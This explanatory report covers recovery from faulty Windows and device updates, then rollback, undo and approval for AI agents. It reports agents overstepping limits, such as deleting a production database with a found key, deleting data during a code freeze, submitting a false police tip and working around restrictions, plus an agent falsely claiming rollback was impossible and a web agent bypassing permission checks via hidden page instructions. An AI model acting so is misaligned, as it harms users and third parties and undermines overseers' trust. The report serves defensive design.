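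The recovery environment is software too, and updates can damage it. After the Windows 11 security update of 14 October 2025, USB keyboards and mice still worked normally in Windows but stopped working in the recovery environment, so users couldn't navigate any of the repair options, according to Microsoft's *October 14, 2025—KB5066835* (2025).

The fault may have been only partial on some PCs. A journalist who tried it could still move the mouse and switch between options, but each input took about four seconds to register, according to PC Gamer's *Windows 11 25H2 has borked the mouse and keyboard controls*. That delay would make the menus tedious to use and a 48-digit key even more tedious to enter.

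Microsoft released a repair on 20 October (Pureinfotech, *KB5070773 fixes USB bug on WinRE for Windows 11 25H2, 24H2*, 2025), but a PC had to start Windows to install it. Anyone whose PC had stopped starting in the six days before then had a broken recovery environment and no simple way to repair it. Automatic recovery might still have worked, since it needs no typing, but only if Microsoft had published a repair for whatever had stopped the PC.

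On Windows 10 the damage lasted much longer. An update released the same day left the recovery environment on affected PCs unable to start, and Microsoft didn't repair it until 3 March 2026, 140 days later, according to Windows Central's *Windows 10 is in its last days* (2026). Most owners would have had no reason to notice, because people rarely open the recovery environment until something else has failed.

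### The Windows failures of December 2025 to February 2026

In January 2026 some Windows 11 PCs stopped starting after that month's security update. They showed a black screen and an error meaning that Windows couldn't open the disk it starts from. Microsoft traced the fault to a failed attempt to install the December update. The PCs had been "left in an improper state after rolling back the update", according to an advisory quoted in PC Gamer's *Microsoft says the Windows 11 boot failure bug is linked to another* (2026).

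After the December rollback, the PCs ran the earlier version for weeks, and nothing was visibly wrong until they tried to install another update. It is less clear what the "improper state" was. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 BSOD* (2026) suggests that some combination of startup settings, disk state and records of installed updates was left half changed, but this is the site's guess.

Microsoft first prepared what it called a partial resolution, which would stop more PCs in the improper state from failing when they tried to install an update. It would not keep PCs from getting into that state or repair those that no longer started. Owners of PCs that no longer started had to use the recovery environment or external media to uninstall updates or repair Windows, according to Notebookcheck's *Windows 11 boot failures officially blamed on a chain of bad updates* (2026). The fault affected a limited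 number of physical PCs, mostly in companies, and apparently no virtual machines.

Microsoft said in a private advisory that the update of 10 February 2026 "fully resolved" the issue, according to Geo News' *Windows 11 boot problems can be fixed by KB5077181 update* (2026). Microsoft made no public announcement, and its public notes, *February 10, 2026—KB5077181* (2026), don't mention the fix, so an administrator who relied on them wouldn't have known that the update mattered for PCs with a failed December installation. PCs already unable to start might still need manual recovery or help from Microsoft, according to *Microsoft Releases Fix for Windows 11 Black Screen and Boot Failure* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT. Some users also reported new network and installation problems after the February update, according to Notebookcheck (2026).

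Installing the update in a second slot might have prevented this failure, because a failed installation would have left the working system unchanged, with nothing to reverse. Windows changed the copy it was running and then tried to change it back, which on these PCs didn't restore the original state.

Quick machine recovery had little chance to help because most of the affected PCs belonged to companies, where it is off unless an administrator turns it on.

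### Laptops and household devices in 2026

In 2026, makers of other devices also had to deal with updates that stopped those devices from working. Their options for fixing a device depended mostly on whether some part of it still ran.

Jacobs writes in *HP BIOS updates are bricking laptops through Windows Update* that owners of HP ZBook and EliteBook laptops reported freezes on startup or crashes after Windows Update automatically installed faulty firmware. Reinstalling Windows can't repair the firmware. Some owners restored an older version because their laptops could still download firmware over a network by themselves, but this worked only with HP's own network adapter, which many owners presumably didn't have at hand.

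Some Philips Hue Bridge Pro hubs, which control smart lights, failed only when the owner had turned off automatic updates for a long time and then started a waiting update by hand. Philips said that this had affected fewer than 100 hubs and released a corrected version in July, according to Android Authority's *There's finally a fix for this device-killing smart home glitch* (2026). The new version protects hubs that still work, but the release notes describe the failed hubs as being in an "unrecoverable state".

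In September, Samsung accidentally released an unfinished update for its smart refrigerators during a test. Refrigerators in South Korea lost power and went offline just before the Chuseok holiday, when many families stock up on food. One owner reported throwing away 20 kilograms of food. Samsung stopped distributing the update and promised an emergency fix, according to TechSpot's *Samsung confirms faulty update bricked its smart refrigerators, promises an emergency fix*. A fix can't undo the food losses, and a refrigerator that is offline can't download it in the usual way.

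Eight Sleep replaced hardware after a firmware fault disabled some of the hubs that control its heated and cooled mattress covers. The company changed the software on the affected models to reduce further failures and offered free repairs or replacements, even out of warranty, according to Engadget's *Eight Sleep is replacing older smart bed hubs*. The offer included customers whose hubs still worked.

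| Device | Help for devices that still worked | Help for devices that had failed |
|---|---|---|
| HP laptops | HP referred owners to its support staff | The same, though some owners restored older firmware over a network |
| Philips Hue Bridge Pro | Corrected version | Philips described the state as unrecoverable |
| Samsung refrigerators | Samsung withdrew the update | Samsung promised a fix and considered compensation |
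| Eight Sleep hubs | Software changes, with early repair or replacement | Free repair or replacement |

Replacing the device is the only one of these remedies that works whatever has failed, but it is slow. One Eight Sleep customer complained of a two-week wait. It is also practical only for small numbers of devices, such as Eight Sleep's hubs, and would have been impossible for 8.5 million PCs.

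### What would show that the remedies work at scale

Quick machine recovery has yet to prove itself in an outage the size of CrowdStrike's. A useful test would follow PCs through each stage of the process, because a PC has to pass all of them. Suppose that in the next outage 60% of the affected PCs have the feature on, 80% of those can connect, 90% of those can get past the disk encryption and the repair works on 95% of the rest. The share that recovers by itself is

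0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 41%.

Of 8.5 million PCs, about 5 million would still need a technician. The percentages behind this estimate are invented, but Microsoft's real figures would have to cover every PC that failed. If Microsoft reported only that the repair worked on 95% of the PCs that installed it, the feature would seem far more effective than it was.

Microsoft's *Get your Arc-enabled Windows servers back online faster with Windows Recovery Environment* (2026) describes a page where administrators can see which of their servers have the recovery environment turned on and which are recovering. They can also turn it on for all eligible servers at once. A server that can't connect presumably can't report that it is trying to recover, so administrators would have to count those servers separately.

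Companies can test automatic repair before an outage, using a Microsoft test mode that simulates a crash and takes the PC through the repair. If a company tried it on 300 randomly chosen PCs and all of them recovered, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its PCs would fail the same test, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. In a company with 30,000 PCs, that could still leave up to 300 to repair by hand. But the test mode requires PCs enrolled in Microsoft's programme for trying unfinished versions of Windows, so few companies could run it on the PCs their employees use.

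Two-slot updates are easier to measure, because a device that has returned to its old slot works and can report the failure. A maker could publish how many devices fell back by themselves after each update and how many came in for repair. It could also send deliberately broken versions to its own test devices, including one that freezes, one that disables the Wi-Fi and one that damages the shared data. Some of the test devices should have gone a year without updates, because the Philips fault appeared only on hubs that had missed updates for a long time. A test on freshly updated hubs would have missed it.

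## What remains after an AI agent is stopped or rewound

Unlike a PC in a boot loop, which does nothing until somebody repairs it, an AI agent that has misunderstood its task can keep deleting files and sending messages until somebody notices. Its owner can then stop it, replace its model with an earlier version, or rewind it to a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of its state. Each of these resets some part of the agent, but the deleted files may still be missing, and the messages have already arrived.

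Suppose a hotel uses an agent to manage its bookings. A builder e-mails to say the kitchen will close for repairs on 10 August, and the agent takes this to mean the whole hotel will close. It saves a note about the closure, deletes the 12 bookings for that night and e-mails the 12 guests to cancel. An hour later, the manager rewinds the agent to before it read the builder's e-mail.

| Layer | What the agent left there | What would reset it |
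|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Its misreading of the e-mail | Dropping the later messages |
| Long-term memory | The note about the closure | Deleting the note and anything based on it |
| Cached computation on the model's server | Results calculated from the misreading | Rebuilding the cache |
| Files and databases | 12 missing bookings | Restoring a copy |
| Outside world | 12 e-mails | Nothing the hotel holds |

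The rewind takes care of the first row. Whether it also covers the next three depends on how the agent's developers built it.

### Layers of state

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) uses *harness* to mean all the code that runs between one call to an AI model and the next. The harness runs the model's commands, assembles its next input and stores its memories, so it also has to do the rewinding.

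The conversation is the easiest layer to rewind, because the harness only has to leave the later messages out of what it sends to the model. Rewinding is harder when a conversation has grown so long that the harness has replaced the older messages with a summary. In tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, these summaries kept on average only 17% of the limits that users had set, so a checkpoint that contains only the summary would restore an agent without most of those limits.

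Rewinding the conversation alone can also cause new mistakes. If the hotel's agent had listed the August bookings earlier that day, the rewound conversation would still show 12 guests on the 10th, while the database would show none. The agent might tell one caller that the hotel is full, then check the database and sell the same rooms to the next.

An agent's long-term memory is designed to outlast the conversation. If the manager rewinds only the conversation, the note about the closure stays, and the agent may also cancel the next booking for 10 August. Shah and Kathrotia describe a web agent that read a manipulated product page and saved the instructions hidden in it. The agent later recalled them on other websites and bypassed permission checks. Closing the first conversation would not have removed those instructions.

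Memories also change after the agent saves them. A harness may merge several notes into one, so that "closed on 10 August" becomes part of a general note about the hotel's summer season. To undo the merge, someone needs to know which conversations each note came from. Shah and Kathrotia therefore want the harness to keep the original messages for as long as any memory based on them exists.

*Always-On Agents* includes in an agent's lasting state not just notes but also permissions, login credentials, unfinished commitments and triggers that start the agent later. If the hotel's agent had scheduled a reminder to guests for 9 August, stopping the agent today might not cancel the reminder. The survey calls rollback "the rarest capability" in the life cycle of such state.

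Some records should not be rewound with the agent. Suppose a user approves one payment of $200, the agent makes it, and the user then rewinds the agent to fix something else. If the record of the approval is rewound too, the approval looks unused and the agent could pay again. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping approvals, and a count of how often the agent has used each one, in a separate store that the agent can't change.

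Cached computation is the least visible layer. As a model reads text, its server can store intermediate results, called the *KV cache*, to avoid recomputing them at the next message. If the server keeps this cache after a rewind, text that is no longer in the conversation can still affect what the model does. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment on seven families of models with downloadable weights, in which leftover results changed a decision in 25 of 63 audited cases. Rebuilding the cache solved the problem every time.

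That is about 40%, but the rate in ordinary use is probably lower because the fault requires a server that keeps the same session going across the rewind. Shah and Kathrotia expect less trouble on servers that reuse stored results only for identical text, since the dropped messages would no longer match. A company that rents its model may be unable to inspect the cache, so starting a new session seems safer than continuing the old one.

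Files and databases need their own copies. Shah and Kathrotia report that checkpoints of the whole system, taken after each step that changed files or running programs, restored the agent's computer where rewinding the chat had failed. A narrower checkpoint can miss many changes. If a coding tool copies only the files its own editor is about to change, it has no copies of 40 other files that the agent rewrites by running a script. AWS's CodeDeploy has a similar gap with files that its scripts create. Even a checkpoint of the whole computer doesn't include a database on another company's servers.

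The last layer is everything that has already left the system. The 12 guests have received the e-mails, and some may have booked another hotel within the hour.

### Choosing the point to return to

Rewinding an agent also requires knowing where it went wrong. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps overnight and makes its mistake at step 90. Rewinding to step 150 keeps the mistake, while rewinding to step 10 throws away about 80 good steps.

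Finding the step that caused a failure is difficult. On a collection of failures by teams of agents, the best of three early methods identified the responsible step in only 14.2% of cases, according to Shah and Kathrotia. Ordinary logs also lack useful details. When researchers replayed existing agent logs through a monitoring program, they found that the logs rarely included approvals and never included times.

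Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness log every movement of state, such as a saved memory or a rewind, in a record the agent can't edit. In 240 test runs with deliberately introduced faults, these records showed causes and violations that ordinary logs did not show. Because they chose the faults themselves, real failures may be harder to trace.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, had a coding agent working on a routine task in a test copy of the system. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

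According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent ran into a problem with login details and tried to fix it by deleting a *volume*, a storage disk that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway and that held its live database. To do this, the agent used a digital key it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses, but it allowed almost any operation on the account, including deletion. A single request deleted the volume in nine seconds, along with the backups Railway stored on it.

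Published accounts disagree about how much data PocketOS recovered. When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, his newest usable backup was three months old, and he described all later bookings and customer signups as gone. Techzine also reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months. But Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, said the customer was running again "with all their data". Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) also described the recovery as apparently complete.

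Most of the disagreement comes from timing. Techzine's article follows Crane's first post and doesn't mention Railway's recovery. Crane announced the recovery on Sunday according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), or on Monday according to Euronews (2026). His confirmation carries some weight because he had been furious with Railway, and none of the later accounts mentions records that were still missing. But nobody has published a comparison of the database before and after, so the claim that "all" the data was recovered rests on Railway's word.

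Crane and Railway also say that the restoration took 30 minutes, counting from when Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacted Crane. By then, PocketOS had been without its data for about two days, and Crane says he had publicly alerted Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion.

Railway could restore the data because it keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Railway already kept volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours before erasing them, but the older route that the agent used erased them at once. Railway has since added the delay to that route.

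The recovery came too late for the weekend. On Saturday people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mail confirmations, which survived because they were in other systems that the key could not access. When Railway returned Friday's database, somebody presumably still had to combine it with the data the rental companies had entered since.

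### Losses that need a separate copy

Railway could not rescue every deleted database. In May 2026 another customer, docrocket-mad, asked for the same help on Railway's forum, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, after accidentally deleting all the tables in a running database. The business, which taught science to children, had lost bookings, customer details and financial records. The reply marked as the solution said that PocketOS's agent had deleted the disk itself, which Railway guards against. Here the disk was working normally and the deletion was a valid command, so Railway could not reverse it without backups that the customer had set up.

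An agent with access to a database can do the same damage with one command. Railway offers an optional protection that continuously copies the database's log of changes to separate storage, so a customer can restore the database to a chosen moment in roughly the past four weeks. This only works from the first backup after the customer turns it on, so turning it on after an accident doesn't recover the earlier data.

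An agent that has deleted data is not a reliable source on whether the data can be recovered. In July 2025, an AI coding agent made by Replit deleted a live company database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. According to Fortune (2025), it had been told not to proceed without human approval. Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur testing the tool, wrote that the agent also told him a rollback was impossible, but that the rollback worked.

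Explanations that agents write after an accident deserve similar caution. Replit's agent attributed its deletion to panic, and PocketOS's agent listed the safety rules it had broken. Both texts spread widely as confessions. Shah and Kathrotia want the harness, rather than the model, to record events because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

A backup can also fail when someone needs it. In October 2026 the Swedish channel TV4 postponed a season of the reality competition *The Challenge Sverige* from 22 November to 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared. According to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*, sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the edit. Aftonbladet put the loss at several hundred days of work.

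TV4 disputes that an agent was responsible. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, it first said it knew nothing about one, then that no agent had acted independently, and finally that an investigation had found "the human factor", not AI. Both versions could be partly true if someone gave an agent too much access, but TV4 has kept the details private.

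Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that Mastiff's backup failed but the raw footage survived, as do the other accounts. Editors can therefore remake the season, but the new version won't be identical, and viewers will get it months late.

### A false tip to the police

An intact copy kept elsewhere could have completely replaced PocketOS's deleted bookings and the deleted Swedish edit. A copy doesn't help when an agent has given something to another person or organisation, because the problem is now in their records or memory.

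At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. It falsely claimed to recall seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch.

The model was running in an automated test where it made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's 9 October report. The model had instructions not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms.

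Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. It also ended the test process and added a check for future tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). Ending the process prevented further tips from that test but left the first one in the police records.

Restoring a backup would not have solved this. The police had lost no data and found no sign of a break-in. Restoring every computer at Anthropic to its state on 17 July would have left the tip where it was, and restoring the police website to that date would have removed it along with every genuine tip sent since.

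The tip did little harm because it was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached investigators. Officials didn't explain why it was marked that way. If a detective had read it, the police might have spent days looking for someone who fitted the description, and perhaps questioned an innocent neighbour. Deleting the tip afterwards would not have recovered the lost time or erased the neighbour's memory of the interview.

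Anthropic's report covers other cases of this kind. In one, a model submitted forms on an unnamed government website when it should have stopped before submitting (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). The Insider reports that the company's agents also filed 20 incomplete, false visa applications through the US State Department's website. Anthropic says most of the incidents involved "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish a task. The company is changing its training to make this less likely.

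Anthropic also says the incidents had minimal real-world impact. This seems right for the Philadelphia tip, but the limited impact depended on a spam label that Anthropic didn't control. The police didn't know about the tip until the company told them, so they couldn't have corrected the mistake themselves.

The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". The delay matters because the main remedy for a false statement is a compensating action, in this case a correction, which works best before anyone has acted on the statement. PocketOS's bookings from Friday were as accurate when Railway restored them as they had been before the deletion, but a correction that arrives after 81 days may come after a detective has already visited the neighbour.

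## Undoing agents' actions afterwards or approving them beforehand

A person who checked every form before Claude submitted it could have stopped the false police tip, but would also have had to read all the harmless forms. Some developers avoid that work by limiting how much damage agents can do, letting them act, and then undoing or offsetting their mistakes. Others want a person to approve any action that nobody can undo.

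### Checking results instead of plans

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for letting agents act before people check their work. At the time, people usually checked an AI model's code or commands before running them. Patil and colleagues argued that judging a result is often much easier than predicting it from code. For example, someone who asks an agent to tidy a spreadsheet will quickly see that a column is missing but may overlook the line of code that deletes it.

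Their system lets the user undo the agent's actions where possible, for instance by saving a copy of an e-mail before deleting it. Where undo isn't possible, "damage confinement" limits what the agent may do. A user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not give the agent access to their bank account.

Confinement doesn't help much in Patil and colleagues' main example, in which an assistant sends a sensitive e-mail to the wrong person. Blocking the assistant from sending e-mail would prevent the mistake, but the assistant then couldn't do its job.

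Undo works best when an agent acts only inside a system that its owner can reset completely. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on long tasks in such environments in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*. When an agent got stuck, their method restored an earlier state of the environment but let the agent keep notes on what had gone wrong. This raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points.

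### Delaying what nobody can undo

The idea of treating irreversible actions differently comes from database research. Gray compared a database's log of changes to the string that Theseus unwound in the Labyrinth, which let him retrace his steps but not undo killing the Minotaur.

Gray's rule for such "real" actions is to delay them until the program has finished everything that might fail. A cash machine, for example, should check the card and record the withdrawal before it hands over any money. If the program fails before then, the system can erase the record, and no money has left the machine. Gray also numbered each delayed action so that the machine can ignore duplicates if a crash makes the system repeat an instruction.

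An agent can follow the same rule by holding its e-mails in an outbox until it has finished the task and a person has looked at them. But many tasks need replies from other people or systems before the agent can finish. For example, an agent can't choose a hotel near a conference until it knows which venue has accepted the booking.

Gray illustrated this problem with the example of a travel agent. The airline and the hotel each regard a booking as final, so cancelling one takes a compensating action. He proposed that each completed step should record how to compensate for it. If nothing else worked, the compensation could be a message asking a person for help.

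### Sagas and a failed travel booking

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, turned this approach into a general method. They divide a long job into steps T₁ to Tₙ and give each step except the last a compensating step, C₁ to Cₙ₋₁. The system then guarantees that it will run either the whole job,

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ,

or the first *j* steps followed by their compensations in reverse order,

T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁.

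Suppose an agent books a flight for $600, a hotel for $400 and a rental car, in that order, but no cars are left:

| Step | Action | Customer has paid |
|---|---|---|
| T₁ | Book the flight | $600 |
| T₂ | Book the hotel | $1,000 |
| T₃ | Try to book a car, and fail | $1,000 |
| C₂ | Cancel the hotel for a full refund | $600 |
| C₁ | Cancel the flight, less an $80 fee | $80 |

The customer has no trip and has lost $80. If the agent had tried the car first, the failure would have cost nothing. Microsoft's advice to leave irreversible steps until after the critical checks therefore also makes sense for steps that are expensive to cancel. Some services make this easier by letting customers reserve first and confirm later. Restate, which makes software for running sagas, says in its documentation that such reservations usually expire if nobody confirms them.

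A compensation must also preserve changes other people have made since the agent acted. Suppose an airline had sold 100 seats before the agent booked one, and then sold six more. If the airline cancelled the agent's booking by restoring the old total of 100, the total would omit the six later sales. Garcia-Molina and Salem therefore say the compensating step should subtract one from the current total, giving 106.

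Other people can also see a saga's unfinished results. If the agent briefly held the hotel's last room, the hotel may have turned away another guest, and cancelling the booking won't bring that guest back.

Compensations can fail too. According to *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, a compensation must finish once it has started, because abandoning it halfway makes no sense. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest preparing a second way to compensate, or having a programmer repair the failed compensation by hand while other jobs continue.

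Their method assumes that programmers have written the compensating steps in advance. An AI agent chooses its own steps as it works, so it may take one that nobody has written a compensating step for.

### How a restored agent can pay twice

Restoring an agent to a checkpoint can cause a new external effect. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) describes an agent that sends someone $500 and then crashes. Its software automatically restores a checkpoint from just before the payment. The restored agent has no record of the payment, so it sends the money again.

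Banks guard against this with the kind of numbering Gray described. An ordinary program repeats its request with the same reference number, and the bank ignores the duplicate. An AI model writes the request again from scratch and may make up a new number, so the bank treats it as a new payment and Bob receives $1,000. In tests with a simulated bank, Zheng and colleagues restored the agent 10 times, and it paid twice every time. It never paid twice in 10 runs without a restore.

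Zheng and colleagues also tested whether a restored agent could reuse a spent approval, as in the earlier example of the $200 payment. When the service receiving the approval checked only whether it was genuine, both attempts to reuse one succeeded. When the service kept its own list of used approvals, it rejected every reuse. Zheng and colleagues treat these as security problems, because a dishonest person could cause a restore on purpose. None of the 12 widely used agent systems they looked at guaranteed that an action would happen only once.

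Their remedy is a log of external effects kept outside the checkpoint. For the payment to Bob, the log would record the tool, the amount and the recipient. After a restore, the system compares each new request with the log:

- If the agent asks to pay Bob $500 again, the system returns the bank's original answer without paying.
- If the agent asks to pay someone else, the system blocks the request until someone explicitly starts a new line of work.
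- If the agent tries to use a spent approval, the system tells it that the approval is no longer valid.

Zheng and colleagues have not yet built this system. It would use a second AI model to decide whether two requests mean the same thing, and that model could be wrong.

The log may also have gaps. If the computer crashes after the bank has paid but before the system has written the entry, nobody can tell from the log whether Bob has the money. Under the rules in *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (2026), a restored agent can't continue while the outcome of an external effect is unknown. The program that applies these rules reads only the log, so someone has to find out separately whether the bank paid.

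A simpler precaution is to let ordinary software, not the model, choose the reference number. Restate's example uses the customer's ID, so a retry can't create a second booking. The number should probably identify the task as well, or a customer who wants two bookings will get only one.

### Five classes of reversibility

To decide which actions need approval, developers first have to know which ones they can undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, published a classification for this purpose in November. It sorts each action before the agent takes it:

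| Class | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Reading a file | Act |
| R1, restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | Booking a room with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Removing a colleague's access to a system | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Sending a document to people outside the company | Never act without explicit approval |

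An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three requirements for exact restoration:

1. Somebody has a complete record of the earlier state, from a version history or a copy made before the action.
2. The agent or person responsible already has the authority to write that state back, without needing anyone else.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

PocketOS's deleted database failed the second requirement, because only Railway could restore it. The false police tip failed the third requirement as soon as the police received it.

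The class depends on how the agent uses a tool. The same editing tool can preview a change, which has no effect, or overwrite a file. The software assigns R4 to any action it doesn't recognise. A developer can have the system treat a private edit as R1 by saving a copy first, but if the copying fails, the edit keeps its stricter class.

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools that AI agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. They rated 333 as having no effect. Of the 203 that change something, they rated 115 (57%) irreversible and 31 (15%) restorable. These figures count tools, not how often agents use them, and a coding agent may edit a thousand files for every message it sends.

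The ratings are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi made with AI help. Sufi then reviewed 150 of them and gave a rating to 148, of which 75 matched the draft. Another 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. The matches were very unevenly spread:

| Draft class | Tools Sufi rated | Same class as the draft |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

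The two sets of ratings mostly agree about actions that are harmless or irreversible but disagree about nearly everything in between. Anyone who relies on undo needs those middle ratings to be right. The draft classified 31 tools as ones whose effects an agent could fully reverse, and Sufi kept only one of them in that class.

Waghmare and Sufi don't treat the 51% match as a measure of accuracy. Sufi, a co-author, approved 139 of the ratings in batches after seeing an AI model's suggestions, at least one of which was wrong. Many differences came from unstated assumptions, such as whether an outsider might have noticed a change or who could reverse it. Independent reviewers might agree more if they settled those questions first.

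### Restoring a file and losing a colleague's work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested what happens when someone else has worked on a file after the agent changed it. They tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit, each on four versions of a text file:

| After the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Merge the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Works | Works | Works |
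| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person to sort out | Removes only the agent's edit |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person to sort out | Leaves the file for a person to sort out |

Suppose an agent changes a price in a document from $40 to $400, and a colleague then corrects the delivery date in the next paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit fixes the price but brings back the wrong date.

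This kind of loss is easy to miss. In another test, the agent created a database table and someone then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its earlier state, so a check comparing the database before the table was created and after it was deleted would have passed, even though the new row was gone. Gray warned in 1981 that undoing one transaction should not undo another's later update.

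Whether an action can be undone also depends on the software involved. When the researchers closed a browser tab containing an unsaved draft and reopened it, Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain text box, but Safari didn't. None of the three restored text from a more elaborate editor. A single label for "close a tab" would therefore be wrong for some users.

The researchers chose these cases to probe particular weaknesses, so the results don't show how often undo fails in ordinary use. They also made the later edits one at a time and didn't test what happens if a colleague is typing during the restore.

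### How often a careful rule would interrupt

Waghmare and Sufi then estimated how many approval requests different rules would cause by working out where each rule would have paused the agent in 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 949 of the runs, the test designers had hidden malicious instructions in material the agent read. The other 1,209 runs were harmless.

The malicious instructions achieved their goal in 47 runs, and in 29 of these the researchers could link the result to a particular action.

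| Rule | Harmful actions paused, of 29 | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Requests per harmless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 | 0.90 |
| Ask before any change | 18 | 1,895 | 1.57 |
| Ask about R2 to R4, and watch for leaks | 29 | 1,904 | 1.57 |

The last rule tracks whether the agent has read any data. If it has, a later message or web request to an unapproved address counts as an irreversible disclosure. All 11 additional catches depend on counting web requests this way. When the researchers counted visiting a web page as ordinary reading, the number of catches fell back to 18.

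Waghmare and Sufi warn against reading 29 out of 29 as a general success rate. They selected the cases, used one model and had to decide how to fit the tests' tools to their own classes. No agent paused and no person decided anything, so the figures can't show how much harm the rule would prevent. Under the rule, only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded would have finished without a request.

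### Whether an apology undoes an e-mail

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses a similar classification, sorting actions into idempotent (which here means they change nothing outside), reversible, compensable and irreversible. It classes a sent e-mail as compensable because the agent can send a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi put a message intended for outsiders in R4 because the recipient has already read it.

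If an agent e-mails someone the wrong meeting time, a correction is usually enough. If the e-mail discloses a patient's test results, a correction would do almost nothing. Deciding by content which e-mails need approval would be more accurate than requiring approval for all or none of them, but another AI model would probably make that decision, and it could also make mistakes.

Zhai and colleagues are interested in users who change their minds while an agent is working. They split the cost of adapting into two parts:

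cost = compensation + abandoned work.

Suppose an agent planning a conference books a venue for May at step 5, orders name badges at step 7 and books catering for May at step 9. At step 12 the user moves the event to June. The method returns the agent to step 4, just before the earliest action that conflicts with the new date.

Zhai and colleagues prove that this is the cheapest single point to return to, as long as going further back never costs less. But their method compensates for everything after that point, so it would cancel the name badges too, even if they have no date on them. Cancelling only the venue and the catering could be cheaper and would keep the badges, just as merging a file kept the colleague's paragraph.

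In tests with simulated tools, the method produced results about as good as starting again and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. Zhai and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can avoid the venue's cancellation fee once the agent has booked. This follows almost directly from their definitions, but it means that developers who want more flexible agents should look for tools with cheaper cancellations as well as better models.

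### Combining the two strategies

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) combines undo with approval. The AI model can only propose actions, and a separate program checks and carries them out. The program applies fixed rules first, then sends unclear cases to a trained classifier, a second AI model and finally a person. Before a destructive action, such as overwriting a file, the program saves the earlier state. Fokou recommends requiring human approval for irreversible actions that affect other systems.

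In a test of 280 harmful requests sent straight to the checking program, the default settings blocked 98.9%, so about three got through. The test did not measure whether the damage from harmful actions could be repaired. Fokou says that no action within the system's own control is truly irreversible, but the experiment with the colleague's paragraph shows that a saved copy isn't always enough to undo an action cleanly.

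Patil and Fokou start from different positions, but Patil and colleagues accept that some actions need limits in advance, and Fokou accepts that some mistakes will get past the checks. Both would let an agent edit a private file if a copy is saved. Actions in the middle classes are harder, such as making a booking with a cancellation fee or changing a colleague's access, and the two sets of ratings in *Can You Undo It?* mostly differed on these classes.

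### When people approve without looking

Requiring approval beforehand protects only if the reviewer rejects bad actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which agents proposed actions that went beyond their task. Participants who decided on actions as they came up approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw (40.3%).

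Among the first 94 participants, those who had written their own rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who decided case by case.

The protection that a rule provides is roughly

share of harmful actions stopped = *g* × *r*,

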